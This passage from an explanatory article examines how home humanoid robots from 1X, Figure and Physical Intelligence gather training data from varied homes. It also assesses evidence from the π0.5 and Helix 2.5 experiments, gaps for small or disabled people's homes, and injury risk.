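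The need for consent further narrows the data, since buyers have to accept that a stranger may look around their home through the robot's cameras. Even buyers who accept this may keep operators out of bedrooms and bathrooms.

Remote operation could help 1X avoid the skew toward easy situations found in Tesla's recordings of FSD. NEO's owners have the most reason to call an operator for chores that the robot can't yet do alone, so 1X should get many examples of those chores.

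### Paying people to film their chores

Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots, relies more on recordings of people. It has partnered with Brookfield, a large property investor, and has begun recording in Brookfield's buildings. Figure's *Project Go-Big* describes Brookfield's portfolio as more than 100,000 homes, 500 million square feet of offices and 160 million square feet of logistics space. Figure may have recorded in only a small fraction of those homes.

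Brookfield's properties could help fill the gap in data from NEO's buyers if they include plenty of rented apartments. But homes in the same managed building often have the same kitchen and floor plan, so a thousand of them might add less variety than a hundred separately built houses. Figure also reported that its robot had learned from human video alone to navigate cluttered rooms, so such video can be useful even though a person's body differs from the robot's.

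Figure's larger source is Index, an app that pays people for video of everyday tasks. According to 智东西's *Figure正式发布Index* (2026), users film themselves doing housework or their jobs, and can also hire a gig worker through the app to come and do the chores while filming. Figure's *Introducing Index* reports 16 million videos and more than 44,000 weekly users after four months. Koetsier's *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump* (2026) reports 115,000 weekly users a month later.

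On average, 1,000 hours of Index contain 373 tasks, 1,146 objects and 116 environments, according to 新京报's *机器人开始向更多人类买数据* (2026), so Figure gets less than nine hours from each environment. Before training, Figure removes poor, fraudulent and duplicate clips and rebalances the rest. The videos come from 108 countries, but these figures don't show how evenly the videos are spread across them, or how many of the 116 environments are homes rather than workplaces.

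Other companies also pay for this kind of video. *To train robots, AI companies are paying people in India* (Hadid, 2026) reports on men and women across India who film themselves doing domestic work. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) covers Memories.ai, a startup that collects such videos from gig workers and whose customers include three leading AI labs.

Paid recordings probably have the opposite skew to NEO's. People are more likely to film their chores for money if they need the pay, so the data may contain many small, crowded homes whose residents could never afford the robot. That could improve coverage, but some equipment in customers' homes, such as dishwashers, may be rare in the videos because fewer of the people filming own it.

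### What more homes add

Physical Intelligence, a company in San Francisco, ran the best experiment on how many homes a robot needs to learn from. In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues describe a model for a wheeled robot with two arms. They recorded such robots for about 400 hours in around 100 homes. (Index was receiving that much video about every 13 minutes when it launched.) The home recordings supplied only 2.4% of the examples in the first phase of training. The rest came from other robots, labelled web images and examples of how to break a chore into steps.

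The researchers then took the robots to three real homes that were not in the training data. The robots had to put dishes in the sink, laundry in a basket and loose items in a drawer, with ten trials of each task. Black and colleagues found that the model succeeded consistently on a variety of tasks in each home. But they gave partial credit, so a robot that moved half of the dishes scored about 50%.

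To measure the effect of variety, the researchers trained versions of the model on robot recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, then tested each version in mock kitchens and bedrooms that were new to it. Every version trained on the same number of different examples, so the experiment separated the effect of variety from that of quantity, which the thermostat experiment could not do. The average score generally rose with the number of locations, which is strong evidence that training on a narrow choice of homes makes a robot perform worse.

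The researchers also trained a control version on data from the test rooms. It did about as well as the version trained on 104 other locations. With training data from that many locations, unfamiliar rooms were no longer much of a handicap, so most of the remaining mistakes must have had other causes, such as imprecise grippers or too little practice at the task.

Recordings from many homes were not enough by themselves. A version that learned only from the 104 locations, without the other sources of data, did significantly worse. So did one that learned only from the test rooms. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), the company's own summary, gives results for a simpler test in which the robot had to put a named object in the right place:

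| Training data | Success with familiar kinds of object | Success with unfamiliar kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 83% | 94% |
| Without web data | 82% | 74% |
| Without laboratory robots | 67% | 49% |
| Without fixed arms in other homes | 57% | 31% |

Oddly, the full model did better with unfamiliar kinds of object. Those objects may have been easier to grasp, so it is safer to compare the figures within a column. The biggest loss came from removing recordings made by robot arms that the team had attached to surfaces in many other homes. This also removed a lot of data, so the loss isn't due only to reduced variety. But the result is encouraging for a company with gaps in its data, because such arms are lighter than a mobile robot and much easier to carry into a home.

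Physical Intelligence's later model, π0.7, is trained with more than the name of each task. It also receives more detailed instructions, generated pictures of intermediate goals and information about how each recorded attempt went. This lets it learn from a wider mix of recordings, and it could fold laundry with a robot that had supplied no examples of that task. If experience transfers between robots this well, a company can fill a gap in its data with recordings from any robot or person in the kind of home that is missing.

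### Thirty rented homes

In September 2026, Figure tested a model called Helix 2.5 in 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Adcock (2026), Figure's chief executive, said the company had rented the homes for the test. Figure had recorded no data in any of them beforehand.

Figure did train the robots for the three chores in the test. It first trained Helix 2.5 on Index, then adapted it to each chore with data from other places, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. The three resulting versions stayed the same in every home. Figure calls the test "zero-shot" because the homes and the objects were new. Staff brought toys, towels and bedding that were not in the data for those chores, and the robots used the beds, sofas and work surfaces already there.

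A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole chore. It had to put all 13 to 15 toys in a basket, fold four towels and put them in a basket, or arrange two pillows and spread a duvet. There were time limits, such as three minutes per towel, and the trial failed if a person had to step in for safety. The scoring was blind, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). 박정환 (2026), in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, reproduces the results:

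| Chore | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Tidying toys | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Making a bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure's text gives the lower total as 9%, although 35 out of 420 is 8.3%. The difference between the two versions is much too large to be due to chance, even though trials in the same home are probably alike.

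The whole-chore rule makes the difference look larger than it would under partial credit. If the robot is equally likely to succeed with each of 14 toys, a 5% chance of putting them all away requires about an 81% chance per toy, and a 40% chance requires about 94%. The share of toys it mishandles would then have fallen from 19% to 6%, while the share of rooms it tidied completely rose eightfold. The two companies' results can't be compared directly, because a robot that put away 13 of 14 toys would get 93% under π0.5's type of scoring and 0% under Figure's.

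This is good evidence that recordings of people can help a robot in an unfamiliar home, but weaker evidence that the variety of homes helps. The version without Index started from random settings and had only the data for its chore, so Index added an enormous quantity of video as well as variety. A better test of variety would compare Index with an equally large set of videos from a few dozen homes. The comparison with a version that started from random settings may also exaggerate Index's practical value, because few companies would start that way. Figure's previous model, Helix 02, started from a model that had already learned from images and text.

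Figure points out that none of the three chores made up more than 1.9% of Index, but 1.9% can still be a lot of video. In September the app was receiving about 35 minutes of video every second, or 50,000 hours a day. At that rate, 1.9% of one day's uploads would be more than 900 hours.

Figure also trained models on four amounts of Index data, each double the previous one. The error in predicting the robot's next movement fell so smoothly that the company could forecast the result for the largest amount from the smaller ones. This suggests that more data will help, but lower prediction error doesn't guarantee that a robot will finish more chores, just as it didn't guarantee good driving in comma.ai's tests.

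### Unfamiliar homes or an unreliable robot?

Helix 2.5 failed in 183 of its 420 trials. Tony Zhao, who runs the competing home-robot company Sunday Robotics, wrote in response that useful work requires both generalisation and reliability, according to 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026). Nikolai Ensslen, who is developing rival humanoid robots, argued that the failures prove Figure's imitation learning can't generalise at all.

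Ensslen's conclusion goes too far. A robot may fail in an unfamiliar home because the home is unfamiliar, or because it fails at that chore everywhere. Telling which requires knowing how often the same robot succeeds in a home it has trained in. Figure made a rough comparison of this kind. Helix 02 had trained on data from the place where Figure tested it, yet Helix 2.5, with half as much data for the chore, matched its success rate in the 30 new homes. If the older model did no better in a familiar place, many of the newer model's failures may have little to do with the homes being unfamiliar. The two models differ in other ways, so this isn't conclusive, but it is consistent with the better-controlled comparison for π0.5.

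Zhao's point is stronger. Sunday Robotics reports that its system folded 778 of 785 pieces of clothing (99.1%). At that rate, it would fold four pieces in a row 96% of the time, compared with Figure's 62% for four towels, but the tasks and surroundings were different. Small errors also have more chances to compound during long chores, although Helix 2.5 recovered from some of its mistakes by stepping back or walking round the bed.

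### Homes of a different kind

The experiments with π0.5 and Helix 2.5 mostly show whether a robot works in a new home similar to those it learned from. They provide much less evidence about other kinds of homes, such as a studio flat, a household of seven or the home of someone who uses a wheelchair. Neither company breaks down its main results by type of home.

Figure's 30 homes were a convenience sample from one expensive region. A writer for 极客公园 thought they still looked a lot like well-lit show homes. Because Figure had rented them, the robots presumably didn't have to work around residents and their belongings. Figure showed a robot squeezing through narrow gaps to make a bed, which is relevant to small flats, but we can't tell from a demonstration how often it would get stuck.

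Figure's training data may well be more varied than its test homes, since Index users in 108 countries must live in many kinds of housing. So Helix 2.5 might do better in a crowded flat than the test homes suggest. But a person can turn sideways or lean over a child in ways that a robot can't safely copy, and more recordings won't help if the robot's body doesn't fit beside the bed.

The right action may also be different in a disabled person's home. A stick next to a chair is clutter in most homes, but if it is someone's walking stick, a robot that puts it away in a cupboard could leave that person stranded. A blind person may need every object to go back exactly where it was, even if that looks untidy. More recordings from ordinary homes would reinforce the wrong habit, as with right turns on red in New York. The robot needs either examples from disabled people's homes or an instruction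 from the resident that it reliably follows.

Examples from disabled people's homes may be scarce in every source. Disabled people have some of the best reasons to want a home robot, but they have lower incomes on average, so fewer of them can afford a $20,000 one. People who find housework difficult are also less likely to earn money by filming themselves doing it. A company could pay to record in the homes that its usual sources miss.

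π0.5's control would be a good way to test these homes. A company could try its robot in ten studio flats, then train a second version on recordings from those same flats. If the second version did much better, the original training data had a gap. If both did badly, the robot's body or its general skill would be the more likely cause. In the walking-stick case, the scoring would have to include whether the resident could still reach everything they needed, since a robot that hid the stick would otherwise get full marks.

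### Injuries and damage

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a recall of NEO or a Figure robot, or of either injuring someone in a customer's home. The most serious allegation concerns Figure's workplace. In a lawsuit filed in November 2025, Robert Gruendel, the company's former head of product safety, claimed that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull and that one had malfunctioned and cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure said that it had dismissed him for poor performance and that his claims were false. Even if the robot did damage the refrigerator, the malfunction may have had nothing to do with training data.

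The lack of reported injuries is weak evidence of safety, because general-purpose robots have done so little work in homes. Figure's trials covered 840 attempted chores, counting both versions of the model. Even if nobody was hurt, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one injury in 280 chores, and a household that used the robot for two chores a day would reach 280 in less than five months. Figure's staff could also step in when a trial looked dangerous. It would help to know how many of the 183 failures ended with staff stepping in for that reason, because those failures matter far more than ones like a badly folded towel.

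Gaps in the training data could be more dangerous in these robots than in a vacuum cleaner. Black and colleagues' robots had no separate system for detecting collisions, so the learned model had to keep the arms away from people and furniture. If the training recordings contained no toddlers, the model would have had no examples of a child reaching into a drawer as the robot closed it.
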